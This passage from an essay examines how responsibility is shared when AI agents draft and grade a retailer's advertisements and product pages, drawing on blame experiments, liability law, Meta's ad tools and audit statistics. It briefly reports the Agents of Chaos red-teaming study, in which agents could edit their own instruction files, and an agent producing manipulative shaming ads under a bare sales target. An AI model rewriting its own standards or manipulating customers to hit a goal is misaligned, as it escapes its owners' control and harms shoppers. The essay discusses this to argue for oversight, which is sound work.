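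The human's share was larger with an AI teammate in all four studies. In the last, some participants imagined themselves on the team and others judged an employee they had read about.

| Whom the participant judged | Human's share with an AI teammate | Human's share with a human teammate |
|---|---|---|
| Themselves | 56 | 45 |
| Another employee | 64 | 55 |

In one study, participants saw the human as having more freedom to act than the AI, and this accounted statistically for a little under half of the effect. It makes sense to expect more of the team member who could have questioned the decision. But participants had to divide a fixed amount of responsibility on the scale, so if they thought software could bear only a little, the human's share had to rise, even if they felt no angrier with the human. The results would have been more convincing if Nyilasy and colleagues had registered their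 plans in advance.

Bocian and Dong (2024), in *Responsibility gaps and self-interest bias*, preregistered three studies with 1,259 people and found that participants gave AI more responsibility for their own wrongdoing than for other people's. The table shows how both results can be true. Across each row, the human's share is about ten points higher with an AI teammate, whether participants were judging themselves or another employee. Down each column, participants gave themselves eight to ten points less responsibility than they gave another employee, whichever kind of teammate was involved.

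*How artificial intelligence is reshaping accountability*, a paper by Piotr Gaczek and Grzegorz Leszczyński from Poznań University of Economics and Business, reports a similar effect among marketing managers, whose work is close to the retailer's. People blamed managers who took ethically questionable recommendations directly from AI more than those who took them from a human team that used AI tools. The managers working with AI also felt more responsible and became less willing to go along with the questionable decision. The other managers had a team to share the blame with, so the comparison is not quite between AI and people.

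*Me and the Other. Why we can't blame the algorithm?*, from Poznań University of Economics and Business, describes three experiments with more than 400 managers, who had to decide whether to use sensitive personal information about job applicants. The managers took more responsibility when an algorithm recommended using the information than when the human resources department did. When the decision broke no ethical norm, the source of the advice didn't affect how much responsibility they took.

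In the Poznań experiments, the AI gives advice and the manager decides. A manager who accepts bad advice from a colleague can say that the colleague knew better, but one who accepts it from software has no colleague to blame. The participants studied by Köbis and by Hüholt could instead let the machine act without them. The brand manager who approves each advertisement is like the managers in Poznań, while the head of the shop, who sets a sales target and leaves the rest to the machine, is like the participants who delegated. We might therefore expect the brand manager to feel more responsible for the shaming advertisements than the head of the shop does, although the head of the shop's instruction produced them.

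### Setting only the goal

Observers seem to blame people less for setting a goal than for choosing the means. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026), participants read about an AI that hacks bank accounts and rated each party's blame from 0 to 100. When the user told the AI to make money by hacking banks, the user got 87 and the AI 47. When the user only told it to make money and the AI chose to hack, the user got 50 and the AI 74. These ratings barely changed when the AI chose the goal as well.

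Separate ratings allow people to blame both parties heavily or neither, unlike the scale that divides responsibility between teammates. The bank-loan stories also do not specify who did what, whereas here participants know which party chose the crime. These differences may explain why participants judged the AI more harshly than the user in this study, even though AI teammates increased the human's share of responsibility in the other. When Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, so that an AI gave the order and a person carried it out, participants saw the person as the greater cause whether or not the order had specified hacking. Adding the AI's developer to the story made the user seem less of a cause but did not change how participants saw the AI's role.

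Much of the reduction in the user's blame rating is deserved, because asking for money, unlike asking for a bank robbery, is innocent. But someone who hopes for a crime and deliberately asks only for money gets the same reduction. The dice experiments suggest that vague instructions make it easier to ask for something dishonest, and this experiment suggests that outsiders will then judge the person who gave them more leniently. A manager who wants manipulative advertisements therefore has two reasons to give her agent only a target.

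People may judge the overseer of a system by whether that person had a choice. *Don't blame me* (2026) varied the number of actions open to a human overseer and found that this affected how much responsibility participants assigned to the overseer and the system, but not to the developer. Having two, four or six actions made no significant difference, so what mattered was having more than one. An overseer who can only approve is in a different position from one who can also reject, but adding further options may not change much.

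### When blame has a price

Unlike a rating on a scale, a jury's verdict decides who pays. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases such as a leaked manuscript and the deletion of a company's data. Participants first divided the fault among the victim, the person who used the AI, the company that deployed it, and the AI itself. About 36% gave the AI some of the fault in at least one case. Participants then learned that an AI is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and divided the fault again among the other three.

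Three jurors who started with the same division of fault in the manuscript case ended up far apart.

| | Victim | Deploying company | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three jurors at first | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| One juror's second answer | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Another's | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| The third's | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

One held the company responsible for its software, and another kept the remaining parties in roughly their original proportions. The third more than doubled the victim's share and reduced the company's, though the victim had done nothing new. In 71 of the 97 cases where a juror had blamed the AI, some of the AI's share moved to the victim or the user instead of the company. In 26 of 95 cases, they ended up with a larger share than they would have had under the original proportions.

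This can decide whether a victim is compensated, because under contributory negligence a victim with even 1% of the fault receives nothing. The jurors rarely moved their figures across such thresholds after learning about them. So if a shopper sued over the false stock figure, a juror who first blamed the writing agent might end up blaming her for believing it, and her claim could fail. Unlike these participants, real jurors hear evidence and argue with each other, but a real verdict form also wouldn't list the AI, so nobody would see that the blame had shifted from it.

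Punishment can also differ from what people say about responsibility. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?*, Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025) had 633 people judge others who had chosen between keeping 100 points and keeping 60 while giving 40 to an environmental charity. Some of the people being judged had read advice from a person or from GPT-4 before choosing. The judges could spend up to 20 of their own points, which were worth real money, to punish someone, and each point they spent took three from that person.

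Participants spent an average of 5.4 points to punish someone who kept everything without receiving advice, 4.3 if the person had been advised to keep everything, and 6.1 if the person had been advised to give. They rated selfish people who had followed an AI's advice as more responsible than those who had followed a person's, but spent almost the same amount punishing both (4.33 and 4.35 points). Fogle (2026), in *Examining Moral Susceptibility in AI vs. Human-Assisted Decision-Making*, likewise reports that the presence of AI alone did not meaningfully change people's moral judgements.

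The marketing managers may therefore be right that people will blame them more for following AI, but wrong to expect a worse penalty. However, Leib's experiment involved advice and small sums, so a board deciding whether to dismiss a manager might act differently.

### From whom people blame to who deserves it

Carro and Lagnado say that they are describing how people judge, not how people should judge. We could infer "the brand manager is to blame" from "most people blame the brand manager" only if we assumed that people judge blame reliably, and several of these results suggest that they don't. Calling a drafter "ALEX-3" changed neither the documents nor the managers' duty to check them, so it can't have made the managers any less accountable. Learning that software can't be sued is no reason to think worse of the victim. We can see that something is wrong with such judgements without knowing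 the correct division of fault, just as we can see that a grading agent's verdicts are inconsistent without knowing which page is better.

A philosopher who follows Strawson, and thinks that responsibility depends on our practices of blaming, might give this evidence more weight. But even on that view, a person doesn't deserve blame just because most people blame her. Otherwise a newspaper campaign could make the junior assistant who had 90 minutes to approve 1,000 advertisements blameworthy just by turning most people against her.

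The experiments are relevant to the dispute about responsibility gaps because one definition of a gap relies on robust intuitions about how much responsibility someone should bear. Intuitions that change with a job title, or with whether the wrongdoer is oneself, are not very robust. The jurors who blamed the AI, however, show how a gap might feel to people who face one. They thought blame was due, and they gave some of it to something that can't pay, apologise or be ashamed.

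Findings about blame are more useful for predicting what people will do. They suggest that customers may blame the person who approved an advertisement more readily than the person who set the target, whatever each deserves. They also help people judge excuses. Suppose the head of the shop says she left the tone to the agent because it writes better than her staff. She may well believe this, and it might be true. But people tend to think better of an AI when they have a decision to hand over, so the board should ask what evidence she had before she delegated, such as a test of the agent's advertisements on real customers.

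## How to divide responsibility for a brand standard and a quality definition

The retailer's board can question the head of the shop whenever it likes, but a customer can't and may have to rely on the law. Courts and legislatures have partly settled who is responsible for an agent's work, mostly by deciding which company pays, and the retailer has to work out the rest itself.

### What the law already settles

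In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot replied that people who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue. This was wrong, although the reply linked to a page with the correct rule. Moffatt relied on the chatbot, and the airline later refused a refund. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia ordered the airline to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

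Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took this to imply that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". He rejected this and held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a chatbot or an ordinary page.

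The decision has limited reach. Business Law Today points out that it does not come from a court. Rivers found that the airline had not taken reasonable care, but Air Canada gave him no information about how its chatbot worked, so the decision offers little guidance on how much testing would have been enough. The case also concerned a false statement. A shopper who bought a coat because of an invented stock figure could bring a similar claim if she lost money as a result. The woman who received the shaming advertisement could not, because "Still wearing last year's coat? People notice" makes no false claim about the coat.

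California's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) prevents anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a claim by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. According to EPIC, it has been in effect since January 2026. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of an earlier draft, *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), found no case in which this defence had succeeded, and cited Air Canada as a company that had tried it. Two business groups worried that the draft would also exclude evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others, but the final version explicitly allows it.

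So the law rules out one defence, but the claimant must still prove everything else. It doesn't set out how to divide fault between the company that trained a model and the company that used it. In a California court, the head of the shop could not argue that the agent had adopted the shaming tone by itself, but she could still argue that nobody could have foreseen it. Matthias's argument about learning machines therefore still applies, but as a dispute about evidence, and the retailer would have to explain why it didn't expect a sales target to produce manipulative advertisements.

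The EU's new product liability rules, in *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), cover products that companies first put on the market or into service after 8 December 2026. The Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* corrected the original wording, "after 9 December", which left products from that day under neither the old rules nor the new ones. Member states must bring national laws implementing the rules into force by 9 December 2026.

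Software counts as a product under the directive. An injured person must prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not carelessness. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court must presume the defect or the link once the injured person shows that it is likely, unless the defendant rebuts it. Where several companies are liable, the injured person can claim the whole amount from any of them, and a contract cannot remove that right. Courts must also consider how a product's ability to keep learning affects its safety. A manufacturer can avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states can restrict this defence.

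However, the directive covers only death, personal injury, damage to private property and the loss of private data. Someone who regrets buying a coat gets nothing under it, and neither does the woman who felt humiliated, unless she suffered medically recognised psychological harm. But wrong fire-safety information on the nightwear page could count against the garment, because a court deciding whether a product was defective looks at how the company presented it and at the instructions for its use. The retailer's liability depends on its role in supplying the nightwear, not on who judged that the page was ready. It is liable as the manufacturer if it sells the nightwear under its own name, and as the importer if it imports the nightwear from outside the EU. If it only distributes another company's product, it is liable only when no responsible company in the EU can be found and it fails to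 name one, or its own supplier, within a month of being asked.

The EU's AI Act comes closest to regulating the judgement itself. The European Commission's website lists the Act's rules on human oversight under *Article 14* and *Article 26*. Suppliers must design high-risk systems so that overseers can understand a system's limits, notice their own tendency to rely on it too much, override its output and stop it. Organisations that use these systems must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The junior assistant who had 90 minutes to approve 1,000 advertisements, and no power to delay the campaign, lacked this authority and support.

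But these duties don't apply yet. In July 2026 the EU postponed them through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in the sensitive areas listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers. INNOQ's summary of the list, *Annex III*, includes education, employment, credit scoring and law enforcement, but not advertising. The retailer's grading agent will therefore probably fall outside these duties, unless the retailer also uses the scores to decide which copywriters to dismiss. For now, the retailer has lighter duties under the Act, such as taking measures to help its staff understand AI.

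Even where the oversight duties apply, it will be hard to tell whether a company has met them. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) gives effective oversight as a key example of a requirement that traditional compliance tests can't easily address. *Automation bias in the AI Act* criticises how unevenly the Act divides responsibility for over-reliance on AI between suppliers and users. A supplier can warn the assistant not to trust the agent too much, but only the retailer can give her more than five seconds for each advertisement.

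### Dividing the judgement into parts

None of these laws determines who should decide what "pushy" means. Judging a single advertisement involves several decisions, so the question of who is responsible for the brand standard has no single answer. The table divides these decisions into seven parts and lists what we suggest an agent may do in each. The owner of a standard is the person with authority over it. The brand manager owns "warm, never pushy", and the head of the online shop owns "ready to publish".

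| Part | What an agent may do | Who answers for it, and to whom |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the work | Report how well past work served it | Whoever gives the agent its goal, to the board |
| Wording of the standard | Suggest wording and point out gaps | The owner, to the board and to customers who object |
| Weights and pass mark | Show what different marks would let through | The owner, to the board |
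| Application to ordinary cases | Decide | The retailer, to customers; the owner, to the board |
| Exceptions | Refer them, or grant kinds that the owner approved beforehand | The owner, to the board |
| Checking | Check facts and flag odd results, but never be the only check on its own work | The reviewer, to the owner |
| Revision | Propose changes and test them on old work | The owner, to the board and to the staff and suppliers affected |

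The shaming advertisements show why the purpose needs its own row. The head of the shop gave the agent a goal, the brand manager had a standard, and nobody connected the two. Whoever sets the goal should be accountable for running an agent without the standards meant to limit it.

The agent decides how to apply the standard, and perhaps nobody at the retailer will ever read a particular sock page. The retailer is still responsible to customers for that page, much as Air Canada was for its chatbot. Inside the company, the brand manager or the head of the shop is responsible for having let the agent decide pages of that kind, and she can account for that choice by showing the tests she ran beforehand.

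Exceptions to a brand standard are easy to overlook because they look like mistakes. Suppose the retailer discovers that some children's pyjamas catch fire too easily, and the writing agent drafts an email that begins "Stop using these pyjamas now". A grading agent that follows the standard might find this too pushy and hold the email overnight for the brand manager to review. To avoid that delay, she should approve an exception for safety recalls in advance. But she should not let an agent make its own exceptions, because it can also find reasons to write pushy emails in the last week of a sale.

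A rule about who may revise the standards needs a technical barrier to back it up. For *Agents of Chaos* (2026), Shapira, Wendler and colleagues set up AI agents with email accounts and their own computers, and twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make them misbehave. The agents could edit any of the files containing their operating instructions. That access helps a personal assistant remember its user's preferences, but it would also let a grading agent relax "never pushy" to "rarely pushy" and then follow the new version perfectly. The retailer should keep its standards where the agent can read them but not change them.

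Companies outside the retailer also shape these judgements. Shapira and colleagues distinguish the provider, which shapes an agent by training the model and building in limits, from the owner, who shapes it through instructions, permissions and settings. Training therefore affects how the grading agent judges writing before the brand manager gives it any instructions. A model update might lead it to accept gushing pages as "warm". The developer should be responsible to the retailer for describing the model accurately and giving notice of changes, and the retailer should be responsible for testing the new version before relying on it.

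If the agent works on another company's platform, as many advertising agents do, that company should answer to the retailer for anything it changes and the figures it reports. A shopper shouldn't have to work out which company caused her problem. She deals with the retailer, which can raise the problem with its suppliers afterwards.

The reviewer has the narrowest responsibility, which is to check carefully within the time and authority she has. If she has too little of either, whoever set those limits is responsible for that. *Who Gets to Disagree With the Model?*, an article on the management site People Managing People, describes what can happen when reviewers lack time or practical authority. From 2014 to 2019, an algorithm in Poland's public employment service sorted job seekers into three categories, which determined the help they received. Advisers had formal authority to override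 it, but they had heavy caseloads and little training, and nobody had told them when an override was justified. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they drew attention from superiors.

The article recommends recording every case in which a person disagrees with the system. If a reviewer has overruled nothing in six months, either the system has been remarkably good or her authority is only nominal. The number alone can't show which. For example, Spanish police followed the ratings of a system that assesses the risk of repeated domestic violence 95% of the time, which could reflect deserved trust or mere habit. The retailer can easily test its brand manager's review by adding a few advertisements with known faults to her queue and seeing whether she stops them.

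### Reasons to give an agent more or less to decide

The table is only a starting point, and the retailer might reasonably let an agent do more in one department than in another. The most obvious reason is that mistakes matter more in some departments. The agent might release sock pages on its own but only prepare nightwear pages for a person to release, because those include fire-safety information.

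Whether a decision can be undone also matters. Staff can correct a web page in a minute, but they can't recall an email from 200,000 inboxes. People Managing People recommends using Amazon's distinction between one-way and two-way doors to sort decisions before assigning them, and giving agents more freedom where a mistake is easy to reverse.

This is sensible but incomplete, because people reverse only the mistakes they notice. The head of the shop could have withdrawn the shaming advertisements on any day of the six weeks they ran. She didn't, because she looked only at sales, which were rising. By contrast, a script can catch an invented stock figure by comparing every figure with the warehouse records each night. The agent can therefore safely have more freedom over stock notices than over tone, provided someone runs the comparison.

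Decisions that mostly affect the retailer also suit delegation better than decisions that affect outsiders. If the agent chooses a playful advertisement over a tender one and it does badly, the retailer bears the loss, and it chose to delegate. If the agent decides how hard to press people to buy a coat they can't afford, much of the harm falls on those people, who had no say in the delegation. Outsiders' losses are also less likely to be recorded, so mistakes in these decisions tend to go unnoticed.

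These considerations can also favour the agent. Suppose a supplier reports at 2 a.m. that a jacket contains an allergen missing from its page. The stakes are high, but the agent can take the page down at once, and anyone can restore it in the morning. Waiting for a person would be riskier, so the retailer should let the agent withdraw pages on its own, even in departments where it may not publish them. The retailer should also let the agent make any other decision that tests show it makes better than people do.

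### The brand standard and Meta's advertising tools

Many companies' brand standards already depend partly on someone else's agents. Meta gives advertisers automated tools for choosing who sees an advertisement and how to spend the budget, and others for altering advertisements or generating new ones. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wants advertisers to one day supply only a credit card number and a business goal and leave everything else to AI, according to Marketing Brew's *How Meta's AI push is changing ad creation*.

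In June 2026 Meta announced a feature called brand memory. Digiday's *Meta courts agencies with expanded ad tools while AI reshapes the industry* says it learns a brand's identity from existing advertisements and uses what it learns to generate new ones. *Meta launches advanced AI ad features* (Hutchinson, 2026) also quotes Meta's promise to generate advertisements "based on what works for your business".

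A tool like this can save a company from explaining its style from scratch, and it may pick up habits the brand manager has never put into words. But it learns "on brand" only as resemblance to past work. If the coat retailer had used it after the six weeks of shaming advertisements, the tool could have continued in the same tone because those advertisements were recent and had sold coats, without anyone deciding that the brand should shame people. The brand manager can guard against this by treating the tool's version of the brand as a record of past practice and comparing its output with a standard she has written separately. If Meta lets her choose which advertisements the tool learns from, she should make that choice herself, because it is part of setting the standard.

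Some of Meta's other tools alter advertisements that people have already approved. Susan Harangi of the agency Edge Marketing found many of these "enhancements" switched on by default, and some appeared on advertisements the agency had launched before the features existed (Gray, 2026, *Agencies disable Meta's AI creative tools*). Edge now switches most of them off. Ori Gold, who runs the agency Bench Media, told Gray that typical problems included a crop that hid a disclaimer and a rewording that changed an offer's meaning.

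Meta's spokesperson told Marketing Brew that since March 2026 the company has saved an advertiser's decision to opt out for future campaigns, and that it does not penalise those who opt out. Even if this is true, it may not answer Harangi's complaint in August, which was about older advertisements and newly added features. A default is a decision made for everyone who doesn't look at the settings, like the cut-off of 0.5 that the retailer's engineer left in place. A default that slightly adjusts the contrast of a photograph does little harm, but the platform should have to ask before applying one that can change what an offer means.

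David Halter of the advertising group Dentsu told Gray that the brand and its agency remain accountable for whatever appears. That seems right with regard to customers, but if the retailer approved one advertisement and Meta showed another, the retailer can reasonably demand that Meta explain what changed and why. California's law would fit this division, since it would stop the retailer from blaming the software's autonomy but let it present evidence of Meta's fault.

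Gold thinks Meta is very good at deciding which approved advertisement to show to which person, but not yet reliable enough to decide what a brand should say or how its advertisements should look. Many advertisers could use this distinction. Bench is automating more of the choice of who sees which advertisement, while keeping tight control over what its advertisements say and how they look. In terms of the seven parts, people remain responsible for wording the standard and applying it to each advertisement, and the system chooses only among advertisements that have passed.

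This works well when any of the advertisements would be acceptable to anyone who might see it. But the system's choices among approved advertisements can still change a brand. Suppose the retailer approves 200 advertisements, ten of which mention a deadline. If those ten sell best and the system gives them 70% of all showings, the retailer will seem to most shoppers to be always rushing them, even though the brand manager approved every word. An advertisement for paying in instalments might also be acceptable in general, but much less so if the system shows it mainly to people who struggle with debt. The brand manager should therefore also approve the mix of advertisements shown, for instance by limiting the share of showings that mention a deadline, and should ask who sees each advertisement.

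Edge also tested one of the generative tools on an advertisement for an online shop. One version had an AI-generated background but kept the original product image and text. Over a month, the AI version led to five purchases and the original led to none, but the AI version also received twice as much ad spending.

The difference in spending matters a great deal with so few purchases. If the two backgrounds were equally good, each purchase would have had a two-thirds chance of coming from the AI version, because it had two-thirds of the budget. The chance that all five would come from it is

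(2/3)⁵ = 32/243 ≈ 0.13.

So a result this favourable would happen by luck alone about one time in eight. With equal spending, the figure would have been (1/2)⁵, or about 3%. At two-to-one spending, the chance would have fallen below 5% only with eight purchases to none. If Meta's system decided how to divide the money, it may also have shown the two versions to different people, which would further weaken the comparison.

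Harangi said she wouldn't draw a broad conclusion from one test, and presented it as an example of using AI selectively. It is a good example, since the agency changed one thing and kept control of the words. But even a much larger test of this kind would show only that a background sells, not whether it suits the brand or whether an AI system should write the text.

Gold also warned against letting a platform "both deliver and grade its own automation". Meta chooses where an advertisement appears, charges for it and reports how well it did. TechRadar's *Meta announces 'end-to-end' suite of AI advertising and marketing tools* repeats Meta's claim that advertisers now earn $4.13 in revenue for every dollar they spend, 25% more than in 2022. The figure may be accurate, but an advertisement does not always cause the revenue that follows it.

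Suppose the retailer randomly divides 200,000 shoppers into two equal groups and spends £10,000 showing coat advertisements to one of them. In that group 500 people buy an £80 coat, compared with 400 in the other. A platform that took credit for all 500 sales would report £40,000 in revenue, or £4 for each pound spent. But the advertisements added only about 100 sales, worth £8,000, so each pound brought in 80p. The retailer can run this kind of test itself, or pay someone other than the platform to run it. Bench compares Meta's reports with its clients' wider business results for the same reason.

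An independent measure of sales would still not show whether the advertisements met the brand standard. To judge that, the brand manager needs to look at what people saw, which may differ from what she approved. Bench's routine for a bad alteration is to pause the advertisement, switch off the feature, restore the approved version and check again after republishing. This takes time, and Gold and Halter complain that automation can simply move work from making advertisements to checking them.

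### Choosing sales and leaving the style to the system

Some owners would rather not have a brand standard. A woman who sells phone cases online, for example, might have no marketing staff, dislike writing advertisements and not care whether hers are tender or playful. She could tell Meta's system to sell as many cases as it can within her budget.

There is a good case for letting her. The business and its style are hers, so she is free to give up control of the style. What shoppers buy may be better evidence of what they like than a brand manager's taste, and Meta's spokesperson says that automation gives most advertisers stronger results. She can also switch the automation off whenever she likes. She has still made the value judgement herself, by deciding that sales matter and style doesn't, and she can answer for that decision.

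The people who object to full automation have interests of their own, since advertising agencies earn money from work that Zuckerberg's vision would eliminate. An executive at the agency Deutsch told Marketing Brew that she hadn't yet found a client willing to hand over its advertisements completely, but her clients have spent years building their brands and the owner of the phone-case shop hasn't. Halter argues that companies will find it harder to stand out when they all use the same tools. If he is right, the shop owner is still entitled to take that commercial risk.

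The opposing view is right about style, but not everything an advertisement does is a matter of style. Cases might sell best when the system exaggerates how often phones break, or tells teenagers that their friends will laugh at their old case. People who see such advertisements and buy nothing don't appear in her sales figures, so the goal gives the system no reason to spare them. The dice experiments also suggest that people can easily use a bare goal to ask for conduct they wouldn't spell out. She can leave the tone to the system, but she can't give away other people's claim to honest and decent treatment. She needs to set a few limits, such as requiring true statements about the product and forbidding ridicule, and to check now and then what the system is running in her name. If the platform prevents her from doing either, part of the responsibility moves to it.

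### The definition of "ready to publish"

Responsibility for the quality definition is easier to divide, because more of the definition concerns facts and because the retailer runs the agents itself. The head of the online shop owns the definition. She decides how much worse it is to release a bad page than to withhold a good one, which sets the pass mark. She records that decision under her own name, with a date for reconsidering it. The agent applies the definition to 2,000 pages a day.

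Suppose that on a typical day the agent releases 1,700 pages, withholds 180 and refers 120 to the person who maintains the definition, because it is uncertain or has met a new kind of case. At two minutes each, the referrals take four hours, so she might share them with a deputy. When she decides that a dressing gown counts as nightwear, she should add this to the definition so that the agent doesn't keep referring pages to her with the same question.

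The number of referrals should fall as the definition improves, but it could also fall because the agent has stopped recognising hard cases. In Shapira and colleagues' experiment, the agents generally couldn't recognise when a task was beyond them and hand it to their owner. Newer models have replaced the ones in that study, but the retailer can't assume its own agent does better. It needs to check pages the agent didn't refer.

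Each month, therefore, a reviewer reads 300 pages drawn at random from those the agent has released. This takes about ten hours. Suppose she finds no failures. If the true failure rate is *r*, and failures are independent, the chance of drawing 300 good pages in a row is

(1 − *r*)³⁰⁰.

If 1% of the released pages fail, the chance that a sample of 300 contains no failures is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.049. A higher failure rate would make a clean sample even less likely. Solving (1 − *r*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05 gives a failure rate *r* of 0.99%, so after a clean sample the retailer can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 1% of the released pages fail. Dividing three by the number of pages in a clean sample gives roughly the same limit. The 95% describes the reliability of the method. If the true rate were 1% or more, the method would wrongly give this reassurance no more than about 5% of the time.

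The result is reassuring, but an upper limit of 1% still allows for 510 failures among the about 51,000 pages the agent releases each month. A single failure in the sample would raise the limit to about 1.6%. To lower the limit to 0.1%, the reviewer would have to read about 3,000 pages without finding a failure, which would take 100 hours.

The average can also hide a small group of dangerous pages. If nightwear makes up 1% of the pages, the sample will contain about three nightwear pages. Finding no failures among three pages shows only that the failure rate for nightwear is probably below 63%, since 0.37³ is about 0.05. It is better for a person to read every nightwear page than to rely on a sample. The agent releases about 17 of them a day, which a person can read in 34 minutes.

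The calculation also depends on the reviewer. If she notices only half of the bad pages, the upper limit doubles to about 2%. The pages must also be chosen at random after the agent has released them, so that nobody can predict which ones will be checked. The result covers only one month and one version of the agent. If the developer replaces the model, or a winter sale changes what the writing agent produces, last month's sample is no longer good evidence. The pages that the agent withheld need their own sample, because small makers whose products never appear also have reason to complain.

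All of this measures whether pages meet the definition, but the definition may be wrong. In the test of EvalGen, a product description counted as bad if it mentioned negative reviews. Suppose the head of the shop adopts the same rule. A coat turns out to leak at the seams, dozens of buyers say so, and the writing agent leaves this off the page, as the definition requires. The reviewer reads 300 pages, finds that every one follows the definition, and reports a failure rate below 1%. Yet every page for a product with a known fault could be misleading. Reading 3,000 pages, or all 51,000, would make her more certain of the failure rate but wouldn't help her find the fault in the definition.

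If a page warned shoppers about the seams, she would record it as a failure. By doing her job well, she would help to remove it.

To find a fault in the definition, the retailer needs evidence that doesn't come from applying it. The retailer could start with returns and complaints, which would probably reveal the leaking coat but are less likely to reveal harm to people who never complain or don't know that the page misled them. It could also show some pages to customer service staff and ordinary shoppers, without showing them the definition, and ask whether anything important is missing.

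The reviewer can help by recording separately whether each page meets the definition and whether the retailer should have published it. Suppose she finds that all 300 pages meet the definition but that 40 of them shouldn't have been published. The agent has followed the definition, so there is no reason to retrain it. Her 40 objections don't prove that the definition is wrong, since she may simply dislike the house style. But if most of them concern pages that leave out known faults, the head of the shop should either change the definition or explain to the board why the shop shouldn't tell customers about faults such as a leaking coat.
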